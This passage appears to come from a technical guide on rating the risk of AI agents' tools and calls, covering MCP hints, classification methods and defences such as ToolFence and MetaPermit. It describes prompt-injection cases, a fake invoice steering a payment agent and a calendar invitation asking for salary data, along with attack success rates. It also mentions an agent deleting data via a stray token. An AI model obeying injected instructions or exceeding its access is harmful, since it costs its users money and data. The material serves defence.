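An effect label classifies an action by what it does. AppKit, a toolkit from the data and AI company Databricks, is used to build applications. Its developer reference page *Interface* marks the separate "readOnly" and "destructive" flags as deprecated and recommends a single "effect" label instead. A companion page lists the label's four values as read, write, update and destructive.

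With two flags, a developer could mark a tool as both read-only and destructive, which is contradictory. A single label prevents this, and it also changes which tools need approval. According to Databricks' *Agents*, any label other than "read" makes the software wait for the user's consent by default, whereas only the "destructive" flag did so under the old system.

Google's *Class ToolAnnotations*, which documents Google's version of the MCP flags, contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones. A payment arguably adds a transaction without overwriting anything, so a developer who used that definition could mark initiate_payment as neither read-only nor destructive. AppKit would then run it without approval, whereas the "write" label would require approval.

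Databricks kept "idempotent" as a separate flag, which avoids a problem in a small software library documented on Docs.rs. That library has one label with three values, and turns off automatic retries by default for everything labelled destructive. This makes sense for two of its examples, sending an email and posting a payment, but the label also covers deleting a row, which is normally safe to repeat.

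A single label for a tool is accurate only if the tool's calls have similar effects. AppKit has a tool that runs SQL commands on a database, and Databricks labels it "read" or "destructive" depending on how the developer configures it. By default, the tool accepts only commands that appear to read data, and it runs them in read-only mode because a command that looks like a query can still call a function that changes something. If the developer removes these restrictions, the label becomes "destructive" and every call needs approval, including harmless lookups.

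In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) derives seven labels from five properties: whether an action moves money, how much it moves, whether it binds an outside party, how it changes stored data and whether that change is reversible. Some actions fit more than one label, so Chen checks for an outside party first. A wire transfer to a vendor is labelled an "external commitment" rather than a high-value payment because, Chen argues, no budget can cover the reversal of an obligation to a third party.

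This order of priority gives many different kinds of action the same label. An action can move no money, a small amount or a large amount; it can bind an outside party or not; and it can leave data unchanged, add to it, change it reversibly or change it irreversibly. Of the 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible combinations, 12 get the label "external commitment", and both initiate_payment and send_email would be among them. Chen partly makes up for this by setting how much each action deducts from a fixed risk budget, so larger payments can use up more of it.

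### Why a read/write scale underrates get_bank_details

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades twelve classes of action mainly by reversibility. It lists moving funds as irreversible but enters "n/a" for reading data, so it doesn't reflect the danger in a tool that retrieves bank details. According to a footnote, the "n/a" ignores data leaks and theft through cyber vulnerabilities, which are outside the profile's scope.

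Other schemes give similar results when applied to the two tools:

| Scheme | get_bank_details | initiate_payment |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Read: no approval | Write: approval required |
| Chen | Read-only: no charge | External commitment: goes to a person |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R0 | R3 or R4, depending on whether the bank can recall it |
| Hsu and colleagues | Reversibility not applicable | Irreversible |

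These ratings of get_bank_details, like the weights in *Recursive Governance*, are based on what the tool changes and leave out what it reveals. But if an outsider obtains Harrow Packaging's account number, the company cannot undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure in R4 only when an action delivers content to outsiders. That would raise the rating of an email containing the account number, but the lookup that supplied it would stay at R0.

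The company can correct this problem by rating each tool by the higher of its effect and the sensitivity of its data. This moves get_bank_details from the lowest level to high, and list_invoices from the lowest level to medium.

The correction has to be made for each tool. Hsu and colleagues rate data sensitivity separately and recognise that it can greatly increase the risk of a read-only agent, but their rating applies to the whole deployment. For the accounts-payable agent, it would record access to confidential data without linking that access to get_bank_details. OpenAI's guide rates each tool but doesn't name data sensitivity among its factors.

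Gmail's permissions are an example of a scale based on data sensitivity. Google classes the permissions an app can request as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, with restricted the strictest class. Read-only access to a user's mail is restricted. Permission only to send mail is classed as sensitive, according to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, a software vendor's guide. A scale that rates writing as riskier than reading would reverse that order. Neither scale is enough for an agent with both permissions, because the agent could read private mail and leak it by sending it to someone else.

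### Separate ratings for confidentiality and financial loss

If ratings take data sensitivity into account, get_bank_details and initiate_payment could both be rated high. A reviewer couldn't tell from those ratings that the first can expose data and the second can lose money. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for AI agent safety, separates these harms in its ten categories of consequence, which include one for privacy and confidentiality and another for financial and economic harm.

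Tool ratings can also score each kind of harm separately. The company could rate get_bank_details high for confidentiality and low for financial loss, and initiate_payment the other way round. With a single scale, it would have to decide which tool is worse, and so weigh a leaked account number against lost money. Chen's scheme avoids this comparison by giving reads their own budget instead of counting them against the main risk budget.

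The two harms also need different controls. A £5,000 limit on each payment would block a £480,000 transfer, but would not stop the agent from retrieving every supplier's bank details. Having the company's own software look up the account would reduce that risk, but the agent could still pay a fraudulent invoice if the fraudster were on the list of approved suppliers.

The confidentiality rating for send_email should be high even though the tool doesn't retrieve records, because an email can contain anything the agent has already read. Both ratings would be high for browse_web, because the agent could use it to post account numbers on a website or to buy something. Separate ratings therefore do little to narrow down what a reviewer should check for browse_web.

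## How tools are given their ratings

The accounts-payable company could rate its five tools by hand. An organisation whose agents use hundreds of tools needs something faster, at least for a first draft. There are four main methods:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer's knowledge of the tool | The developer adds labels to the tool's definition | Up to four yes/no hints | Missing or false hints |
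| Rules | Names, descriptions and schemas | Software looks for words such as "delete" | One category per tool | Missing a risk that no listed word describes |
| Language model | Usually the same text, sometimes the code | A model applies written definitions | One or more categories | Confusing neighbouring categories |
| Process review | Any of the above, plus knowledge of the business | A person works out what a bad call would do | A rating with a reason | Misjudging what the software can do |

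### Hints from the tool's developer

MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025. A developer can attach four hints about behaviour to each tool, and any hint left out takes a default value. The last two columns give illustrative values for two of the company's tools.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | get_bank_details | initiate_payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | True | False |
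| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Not applicable | Arguable |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | True | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or systems | True | False | True |

The default values describe the riskiest kind of tool, so without hints, get_bank_details would look as risky as a tool that deletes the company's entire list of suppliers. If an application follows the defaults, a missing hint leads only to unnecessary caution, but a false hint can remove a safeguard.

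The protocol does not check hints against the tool's code. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so applications must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to Model Context Protocol, most applications treat whatever the user installs as trusted.

MCP's designers disagreed about how useful annotations from an untrusted server are. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, thought annotations would be very useful if they were reliable, but asked what an application could do with them if they weren't. Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each application decide how much weight to give it.

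A malicious server has little to gain from making a harmless tool look dangerous, so an application could relax Hosmer's rule by accepting untrusted hints that raise a tool's risk rating and ignoring those that lower it. This would mainly help applications that don't follow the defaults, because those that do already treat an unlabelled tool as destructive.

Many applications don't use the warnings either. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an ordinary MCP tool call through 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the software asked a person for approval.

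### Proposals for new hints

By March 2026, developers had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Two were drafts. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one together, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in the existing hints. The other was broader and covered governance and user interfaces. The remaining three proposals would add hints called unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. An interest group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering the proposals together. The group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, lists six pending proposals and still gives the original four hints as the current set.

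The protocol's maintainers have suggested some tests for new hints. One is whether the hint would change what an application does. Another is whether the hint has to be true to be useful. If it does, the guarantee should come from access controls or a sandbox instead of a label.

A sensitivity label would pass the first test, because an application could use it to ask for approval before a lookup such as get_bank_details. But the developer of a general banking tool does not know which records a particular customer considers confidential, so the customer would still have to check the label.

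### How many tools have hints, and how many hints are true

In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov contacted every remotely hosted server in the official MCP registry and asked for its list of tools (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). They received definitions for 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher had published 45% of them and set all four hints on every tool it published. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint.

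In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) studied 400 randomly drawn servers of the kind users install on their own computers. Only 195 started and responded correctly. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. Among the servers that offered tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none. In an earlier hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools had no hints, so a survey of popular servers would overstate how common hints are.

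A hint can be present without being informative. The destructive hint is meaningless for a read-only tool, but many developers set it on tools they have also marked as read-only. Trofimov and Novikov found the destructive hint on 65.8% of tools, but it was applicable to only 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1% were marked as destructive.

Checking whether hints are true requires reading the code. Yao and colleagues did this for a sample of tools from the official registry, using two language models to identify the destructive ones. Among the destructive tools that their search software picked out, an estimated 5.4% had a hint that marked them as read-only or non-destructive and would also run without the server asking a person to confirm. When the researchers added destructive tools that the software missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%. Some of these hints may be defensible, because the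 models classified some reversible actions as destructive.

A tool's description is a declaration too, and the other rating methods depend heavily on it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) covers 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It found 1,907 tools (9.93%) whose descriptions did not match their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

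Most of the mismatches would not make a tool more dangerous. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the tool could do. About a quarter of the mismatches, roughly 470 tools, involved undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. These tools were just under 3% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool described as a weather lookup that also saves the user's query, updates a profile and sends the query to an analytics service. Anyone who rated it from its description would consider it read-only.

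### Rules that match names and schemas

A rule-based system searches a tool's definition for words or patterns and assigns the category linked to them. Its main advantage is that the same definition always gets the same rating, and an auditor can trace the rule responsible. It also needs little enough computing to run on every tool in a registry.

PolicyLayer, a company that sells access controls for MCP tools, publishes a catalogue of more than 31,000 tools. PolicyLayer's *What is a Tool Risk Category?* describes five categories: Read, Write, Execute, Destructive and Financial. Software assigns them by matching patterns in each tool's name, description and input schema, without a language model. Customers can override the result.

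PolicyLayer's catalogue entry *open_banking_transactions* is clearly wrong. The tool retrieves bank balances and up to 100 recent transactions, and the entry repeats the tool's own description of it as "strictly read-only". Yet the entry lists it as a Write tool with medium risk and warns that an agent could use it to modify data in bulk.

The entry doesn't show which pattern matched, so any explanation is inference. The tool's name starts with "open", which the software may have treated as a verb, as in open_ticket, although it is an adjective in "open banking". The name also lacks an obvious word for reading, such as "get" or "list", and the software may rate such tools as Write by default. A third possibility is that a simple pattern matched "payment initiation" in the description, even though the words appear there in an instruction not to use the tool for that purpose. But that match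 should have led to the Financial category, so this explanation fits less well.

Changing the label to the correct one, Read, could make the company less safe, because PolicyLayer suggests that customers can approve Read tools automatically, and this tool reads people's bank records. The mistaken Write label comes with a suggested limit of 30 calls a minute, although a single call could still reveal 100 transactions. Like the read/write scales in the previous section, the five categories don't reflect what a tool reveals.

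*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on interpreting how agents use tools, has a keyword scheme with the same weakness. It divides 968 tools into three tiers and puts 920 of them (95%) in the lowest. That tier explicitly includes access to financial data, while tools that generate images are in the middle tier. The scheme also puts run-code in the middle tier and python_exec in the highest, although both names suggest tools that run code.

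Missed risks are a bigger problem than odd categories. Yao and colleagues' search software flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete", "send" or "transfer" and did not begin with a word that indicated reading. It also looked for destructive hints, descriptions of permanent effects and code that asked for confirmation. To test the software, the researchers listed every tool in 40 repositories and found 319 destructive ones. The software had missed 265 of them, or 83%.

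The software never found 131 of the missed tools, about half, often because developers had registered them in an unusual way. It found the other 134 but did not flag them, so it flagged only 29% of the destructive tools it found. A company with a complete list of its tools would avoid the first problem but not the second.

Rules can be no better than the text they search, which is often poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters and 3,093 did not describe what their tools return. A missing description of the return value makes confidentiality especially hard to rate, because a read-only tool reveals information through its output.

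### Stein's census: classification by a language model

The rater defines the categories and gives the definitions to a language model with each tool's details, and the model returns a label. The model can use the whole description, so it should be able to tell "do not use for payment initiation" from an offer to initiate payments. Stein's census is the largest example of this method.

Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers by searching GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and by adding servers from the Smithery registry. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to keep only working descriptions of MCP servers with clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers, and the model extracted 177,436 tools from their documentation. The census does not cover private tools, and it captured each server only once, in October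 2025 or February 2026.

The same model then classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, based on the tool's name, description and arguments and a summary of its server. It also classified each server as general-purpose, like a browser, or narrow-purpose, like a connection to one company's service. It gave each server a payment score from 0 for no payment function to 4 for executing payments directly. A server that could only display invoices or past payments scored 1.

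Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning checked the labels. Eight rated 100 tools each and six rated 100 servers each, without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Applied to | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tools | 81% | 0.7 |
| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | Servers | 72% | 0.3 |
| Payment score | Servers | 83% | 0.42 |

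Kappa measures how much better agreement is than chance. Suppose that two people each label 21% of servers as general-purpose, which is close to the share in Stein's data, but choose them at random. They would still agree on about 67% of the servers, because both would call most of them narrow-purpose (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.67). An agreement rate of 72% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The formula is:

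κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The percentages in the table compare people with the model, while Stein describes kappa as measured across the human validators. The kappa of 0.3 therefore suggests that people often disagreed with each other about what counts as general-purpose. If so, a clearer definition might solve the problem, but a better model would not.

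### What the census shows about agents' tools

Stein's best-known finding, that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, is based on the most reliable of the three labels. For servers published by registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%. The finding that general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads is less certain because it is based on the label with a kappa of 0.3.

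The number of servers that could make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so the growth in payment servers may mostly reflect the growth of MCP itself. A summary of the census by Stein's employer, the UK AI Security Institute, gives slightly different starting figures: 46 payment servers, and 24% for action tools.

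Errors in classification matter more when a category is rare. Payment servers make up about 8% of the 19,388 servers. If the model mislabeled 3% of the rest as payment servers (an illustrative figure), it would add more than 500 servers to the count. The increase in payment servers is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact total is uncertain.

The download figures also depend on a strong assumption, because Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The census shows which tools developers chose to install, but not which ones agents called. Suppose all five of the accounts-payable company's tools were on one server. One installation would count as five uses, three of them uses of action tools (initiate_payment, send_email and browse_web), so the action share would be 60%. In the company's illustrative 1,000 calls a day, those three tools account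 for only 60 calls, or 6%.

On NPM, one of the two registries Stein used, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads, so misclassifying a few popular servers could noticeably change the results.

Stein also tried to estimate the stakes of each tool's use by matching the tool to an occupation and using a survey of how consequential that occupation's decisions are. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, but unusually many matched high-stakes financial ones. This method can easily overrate a tool, because people in high-stakes jobs also do routine tasks. In medicine, for example, the tools typically processed images rather than authorising prescriptions.

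### How models go wrong

Other tests suggest that language models are good at identifying a tool's main action and worse at the details. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people label 120 tools and used 100 of those tools to test Claude Sonnet 5. Both the people and the model saw each tool's name, description and input schema. The model agreed with the people on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. It outperformed keyword matching and two other simple methods.

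Agreement on data sensitivity was 77.8%. That is a concern for tools such as get_bank_details, which are risky only because their data is sensitive. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on a typical set of tools.

Language models can rate tools too leniently. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues had a language model label 3,264 simulated tools as read, write or administer. An independent person then rated 150 of them and disagreed with the model on 27. The model had labelled 20 of those "write" when the person chose "administer". If a company used the model's labels and required approval only for "administer" tools, all 20 would run without approval.

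Models can also be too strict. In the study by Yao and colleagues, two people checked the models' labels for 60 tools and were sure whether the tool was destructive in 56 cases. They disagreed with the models on five, and each time the models had labelled a reversible or harmless action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Because models can err in either direction, a company should check a model's labels for a sample of its own tools before relying on it.

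Kappa makes these two studies easier to compare because it corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.70 in both, although raw agreement differed. Parkinson and colleagues report 82% agreement between the person and the labels, and the two models that Yao and colleagues used agreed with each other on 89% of tools. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 40% for Parkinson's three privilege labels and about 63% for Yao's yes/no question about destructiveness.

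The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Shi and colleagues gave a model the descriptions and code of 400 tools, 197 of which had descriptions that did not match their code. The model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the description was consistent with the code. It found all of them when asked whether the description was inconsistent with the code, but about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

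The researchers then asked both questions and had the model reconsider whenever the answers differed, which happened for 38% of the tools. This method found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its warnings were correct. A company could rate tools the same way, by asking both "Is this tool safe to run without approval?" and "Could this tool cause serious harm?"

### Review by people who know the process

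Some of the facts that determine a tool's risk are not in its definition or code. For example, the head of accounts payable would know whether the company's bank can recall a payment made with initiate_payment, how quickly staff would notice a missing £4,800, and whether anyone phones a supplier to confirm a change of account number.

A process review starts with a list of tools and draft ratings. For each tool, the reviewer describes the worst plausible call, who it would harm, who would notice and how the company would recover. The reviewer should then give a rating with a short reason, such as "high for financial loss because the bank cannot recall payments after 4 p.m." The reason lets someone else see when the rating no longer applies.

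The reviewer may not know what the software can do. PocketOS's founder, for example, did not know what the company's token could delete. An engineer who knew the hosting company's permissions might have found the problem without knowing how badly the loss would affect PocketOS's customers. A good review requires knowing both what the software can do and what harm that could cause.

Reviewers also need clear definitions. Yan's three annotators worked from a written codebook and reached a kappa of 0.89 on data sensitivity, while Stein's validators reached 0.3 on generality. The tasks were different, so the codebook may not explain the whole gap. Both groups were also judging tools in general, so agreement among them shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but not that they could predict what a payment error would do to a particular company.

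A reviewer who sees a model's rating first can easily approve it without much thought. Stein avoided this by hiding the model's labels from the validators. A company could do the same for a sample of its tools. If reviewers disagree with the model more often when its ratings are hidden, they are probably deferring to those ratings when they can see them.

Process review is the slowest method. If each tool took ten minutes to review, the accounts-payable company would need less than an hour, but reviewing all 177,436 tools in Stein's census would take nearly 30,000 hours. Large organisations therefore have to choose which tools a person reviews.

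### Combining the methods

The simplest way to choose a tool's rating is to use several automatic raters and have a person review the tool when they disagree. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* had three language models rate each tool on its five-level scale. A person reviewed the tool if the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart.

Having people review a tool only when its ratings are more than one level apart saves time but can miss disagreements that matter. Suppose a company requires approval for tools at level 4 or above. If two models put initiate_payment at level 3 and one puts it at level 4, nobody reviews the ratings, even though the difference determines whether payments need approval. It would be better to have a person review a tool whenever its ratings fall on both sides of a threshold that changes how the company treats it.

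Yan's software uses the model's confidence instead of disagreement. If the model's confidence in a label is low, or its answer is invalid, the software asks the user before running the call. Yan points out that this does not help when the model gives a wrong label with high confidence. If several rules apply to a tool, the software applies the strictest one.

Agreement between methods can be misleading because hints, rules and most model ratings rely on information from the tool's developer. If the developer describes a tool as read-only but it secretly sends data elsewhere, all three methods will probably rate it as safe. Reading the code, or running the tool in a test environment and recording what it does, provides more independent evidence. This is worth doing for any tool that comes from an unfamiliar developer and will handle confidential data or money.

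The accounts-payable company might combine its ratings as follows. All the entries are illustrative.

| Tool | Developer's hint | Rule | Model | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list_invoices | Read-only | Read | Reads business data | Medium for confidentiality |
| get_bank_details | Read-only | Read | Reads financial data | High for confidentiality |
| initiate_payment | None | Financial | Moves money | High for financial loss |
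| send_email | Not destructive | Write | Sends information out | High for confidentiality |
| browse_web | None | No match | Could do almost anything | High for both |

The hint, the rule and the model all correctly classify get_bank_details as read-only. Only the model also identifies the data as financial, and someone from the company has to decide that a leak would be serious enough for a high rating. A system that sent only disagreements to a person might have missed this tool. The company should therefore also review every tool that handles sensitive data or money, even when the automatic ratings match.

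Who should settle a disagreement about a rating depends on what it is about. An engineer can settle a factual question, such as whether open_banking_transactions can modify an account, by reading the code or checking what the tool's access token permits. Whoever is responsible for the data should decide how much harm a leaked bank statement would do. The tool's developer can supply evidence on the first question but should not make the final decision on either, because the developer benefits from a low rating and doesn't bear the loss if the tool causes harm.

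In the example company, an engineer would confirm what each tool can do, and the head of accounts payable would set the final rating. Anyone could raise a rating immediately, but lowering one would require both of them to agree and record a reason. Until they agreed, the higher rating would apply.

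## Rating each call by its arguments and context

The accounts-payable company has rated initiate_payment high for financial loss, and that rating applies to every payment. Suppose that on two different days an employee tells the agent to pay Harrow Packaging's latest invoice. On the first day, the invoice is for £40, and the agent uses the account number that get_bank_details returns from the company's records. On the second day, the latest invoice is a fake for £40,000, which a fraudster has emailed to the company with a note saying that Harrow Packaging has changed banks. The list_invoices tool returns the note along with the invoice, and the agent copies the new account number into the payment. (Both payments are illustrative.)

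The tool and the request are the same on both days. Only the arguments and their provenance (the record of where each one came from) distinguish a routine payment from a large loss. Staff who check every payment will spend most of their time on routine ones, but if they check none, the company loses £40,000.

As with browse_web, no single rating fits a command line, which can list the files in a folder or delete them. Even a narrower tool can have this problem. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that an agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

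### Five steps for rating a call

Software can rate a call in five steps:

1. Read the arguments. The software picks out the values that determine the call's effect, such as the amount and the account number, and puts them in a standard format.
2. Trace their provenance. It finds out whether each value came from the user, the model or the output of another tool. The first account number came from the company's records and the second from an outsider's email.
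3. Compare the call with the user's request. The employee asked the agent to pay Harrow Packaging, and nothing except the email suggests that the second account belongs to Harrow Packaging.
4. Score the call. The software combines its findings into a number or a level.
5. Apply fixed prohibitions. Some calls should never run, whatever their score. The company might prohibit payments to any account number that isn't in its supplier records.

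The software can apply the prohibitions first to save time, because no score can change their result.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling each piece of content by its source as it reaches the model, so that a call's arguments can be traced to where they came from. In the paper's example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant proposes to look up the salary and then email it. The software refuses both calls without having to recognise the text as malicious, because the user authorised only reading the calendar and the arguments came from an invitation.

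The fake invoice is harder to catch than the calendar attack, which needs tools unrelated to the user's task. The fraudster needs only the payment tool that the employee told the agent to use, so a check has to compare both the tool and its arguments with the request.

Labels can also get lost when a model summarises several documents or saves a note for later. Surapani and colleagues say that tracking information through such changes is an open problem. Account numbers are easier to track than most content because the model has to copy them exactly.

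The context available for rating a call also depends on where the rating software runs. A check inside the payment tool would have the account number but not the email that supplied it, and the bank would receive only a valid login and a payment instruction. Software that manages the agent's whole task has access to both the email and the payment, but it cannot stop a call that reaches the bank by another route, just as PocketOS's agent reached the company's database with a token from a stray file. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

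### Scoring the two payments

Surapani and colleagues name five components that a score should weigh, but don't give a scale or formula. The table gives each component an illustrative score from 0 to 3 for each of the two payments.

| Component | What it covers | £40 payment | £40,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the call reads, changes, deletes, sends or transfers something | 3: transfers money | 3: transfers money |
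| Resource | How sensitive the thing it acts on is | 3: the company's bank account | 3: the company's bank account |
| Context | Whether untrusted content influenced the call | 0: account number from company records | 3: account number from an outsider's email |
| Delegation | Whether the call stays within the authority the user gave | 0: pays the named supplier | 2: names the supplier but uses an unapproved account |
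| Behaviour | Whether the call departs from the usual pattern | 0: usual account and amount | 3: new account and unusually large amount |
| **Total** | | **6** | **14** |

The action and resource scores depend on the tool, so they are in effect a tool rating and are the same for both payments. The eight-point difference comes entirely from the other three components.

The amount has no component of its own and raises the behaviour score only if it is unusual. At a company that often pays £40,000 invoices, that amount would add no points, even though a mistake would cost just as much. The company could correct this by making the resource score depend on the amount.

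Adding the scores together also means that a lower score on one factor can let a fraudulent payment through. If the fraudster asked for £40 instead of £40,000, the behaviour score might fall from 3 to 1 and the total from 14 to 12. A company that stopped only payments scoring above 12 would let this one through, and the fraudster could send another invoice the following week. A rule against paying unrecorded accounts would block the fake invoice at any amount. For this kind of reason, Surapani and colleagues insist that a score must not replace fixed checks. In their design, the score only determines whether a call that the rules permit needs further approval or extra logging.

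Shi, Du and colleagues propose dividing trust by risk:

safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

A call with a high margin runs automatically, one with a low margin is blocked, and a person decides on those in between. With illustrative values, the £40 payment has a margin of 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.05, and the £40,000 payment has a margin of 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2. Because the formula multiplies the two kinds of trust, a very unreliable source sharply lowers the margin even if the plan looks sensible. But a fraudster could raise the margin by asking for less money, so this score needs fixed prohibitions as well.

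### ToolFence: fixing the arguments in advance

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested a defence against attacks like the fake invoice, in which the attacker leaves the tool unchanged and swaps one of its arguments. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools. It sees no emails, web pages or other outside content. It returns a list of permissions, each of which names a tool, its effect, how many times the agent can use it and a rule for each argument. There are three kinds of rule:

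- The argument must equal a value in the user's request or a trusted record.
- The argument must appear in a particular field of a particular tool's output.
- The agent can choose the argument freely.

Ordinary software then compares every proposed call with the permissions. For the employee's request, the model might permit one payment, with the amount taken from list_invoices and the account number from get_bank_details. The £40 payment would pass, but the £40,000 payment would fail because get_bank_details never returned the fraudster's account number. If the model had instead named list_invoices as the source of the account number, the fraudulent payment would pass too.

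When an agent needs to make a call that the original permissions left out, a second model reviews the call and its arguments, and can add a permission for it.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The best known, AgentDojo, simulates settings such as an office and a bank, and plants an attacker's instructions in what the tools return. These are the results for agents running on the model Qwen3-max:

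| Benchmark | Type of attack | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Tasks completed under attack: ToolFence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool outputs | 21.2% | 0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| ASB | Instructions in tool outputs and in memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
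| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 50.3% |

Under attack, agents completed more tasks with ToolFence because fewer attacks diverted them. Without attacks, completion on AgentDojo fell slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo tasks, the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, an earlier defence that also stopped every AgentDojo attack, took 81.7 seconds.

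Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using ASB and the model Llama 3.3 70B. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the second model, attacks were no more successful, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks, compared with 40.1% with no defence, evidently because a plan made before the work starts leaves out many legitimate steps.

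In another test, a model judged every call directly, and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. Tasks took 3.6 times as long as with no defence, compared with 1.8 times for the full system, which checks most calls with ordinary software. Slightly fewer attacks also succeeded against the full system.

A separate test measured false refusals, using 227 legitimate calls and 285 unauthorised ones. A rule that approved calls by tool alone let 89% of the unauthorised calls through. When checks on the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses were added, the software let through five unauthorised calls (1.75%) and refused no legitimate ones.

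The size of this improvement depends heavily on which calls were tested. The researchers deliberately added calls made at the wrong stage and repeats of calls the agent had already used up, and the checks on stage and number of uses blocked 226 of the unauthorised calls. Checking the source of the arguments blocked only 23.

All five calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Provenance couldn't reveal the fraud because the user had already believed it and the number came from their request. The accounts-payable company would have the same problem if the employee read the fraudster's email and typed the new account number into the request.

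### MetaPermit: five answers and a fixed policy

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer five multiple-choice questions about each proposed call. The model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the call's arguments and the results of all earlier calls. The last column gives the likely answers for the two invoice payments.

| Question | Possible answers | Both payments |
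|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or reveal private data? | High risk, low risk | High risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a necessary first step, as an optional extra, not at all | Directly |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no | Depends on the model's judgement |

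Ordinary software applies a fixed list of rules to the answers. It refuses the call if the user did not want an action, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if the tool or its arguments don't fit the request. It also refuses high-risk calls when the goal is ambiguous or the tool is optional. Only eight of the 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible sets of answers lead to approval. A company could review all 96 before using the system, and could later find out which answer caused a refusal.

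The two invoice payments differ only on the last question. The model is instructed to reject a value that appears only in tool results and isn't necessary for the user's request. But both account numbers appear only in tool results, and the agent needs one of them to pay the invoice, so the model has to work out which source is reliable.

None of the five questions covers the amount, so a genuine £40,000 payment would probably get the same verdict as a genuine £40 one. ToolFence can check that an amount matches the invoice, but it doesn't measure the company's potential loss either. Both systems mainly test whether a call is authorised. A company that wants large payments treated more carefully would need to add a limit or a score.

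Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks, for a total of 7,545 attacks per model:

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: MetaPermit | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: MetaPermit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5% | 0% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 31.9% |

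The 0.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 comes from six cases where the attacker's text appeared in the model's reasoning but the agent never made the malicious call.

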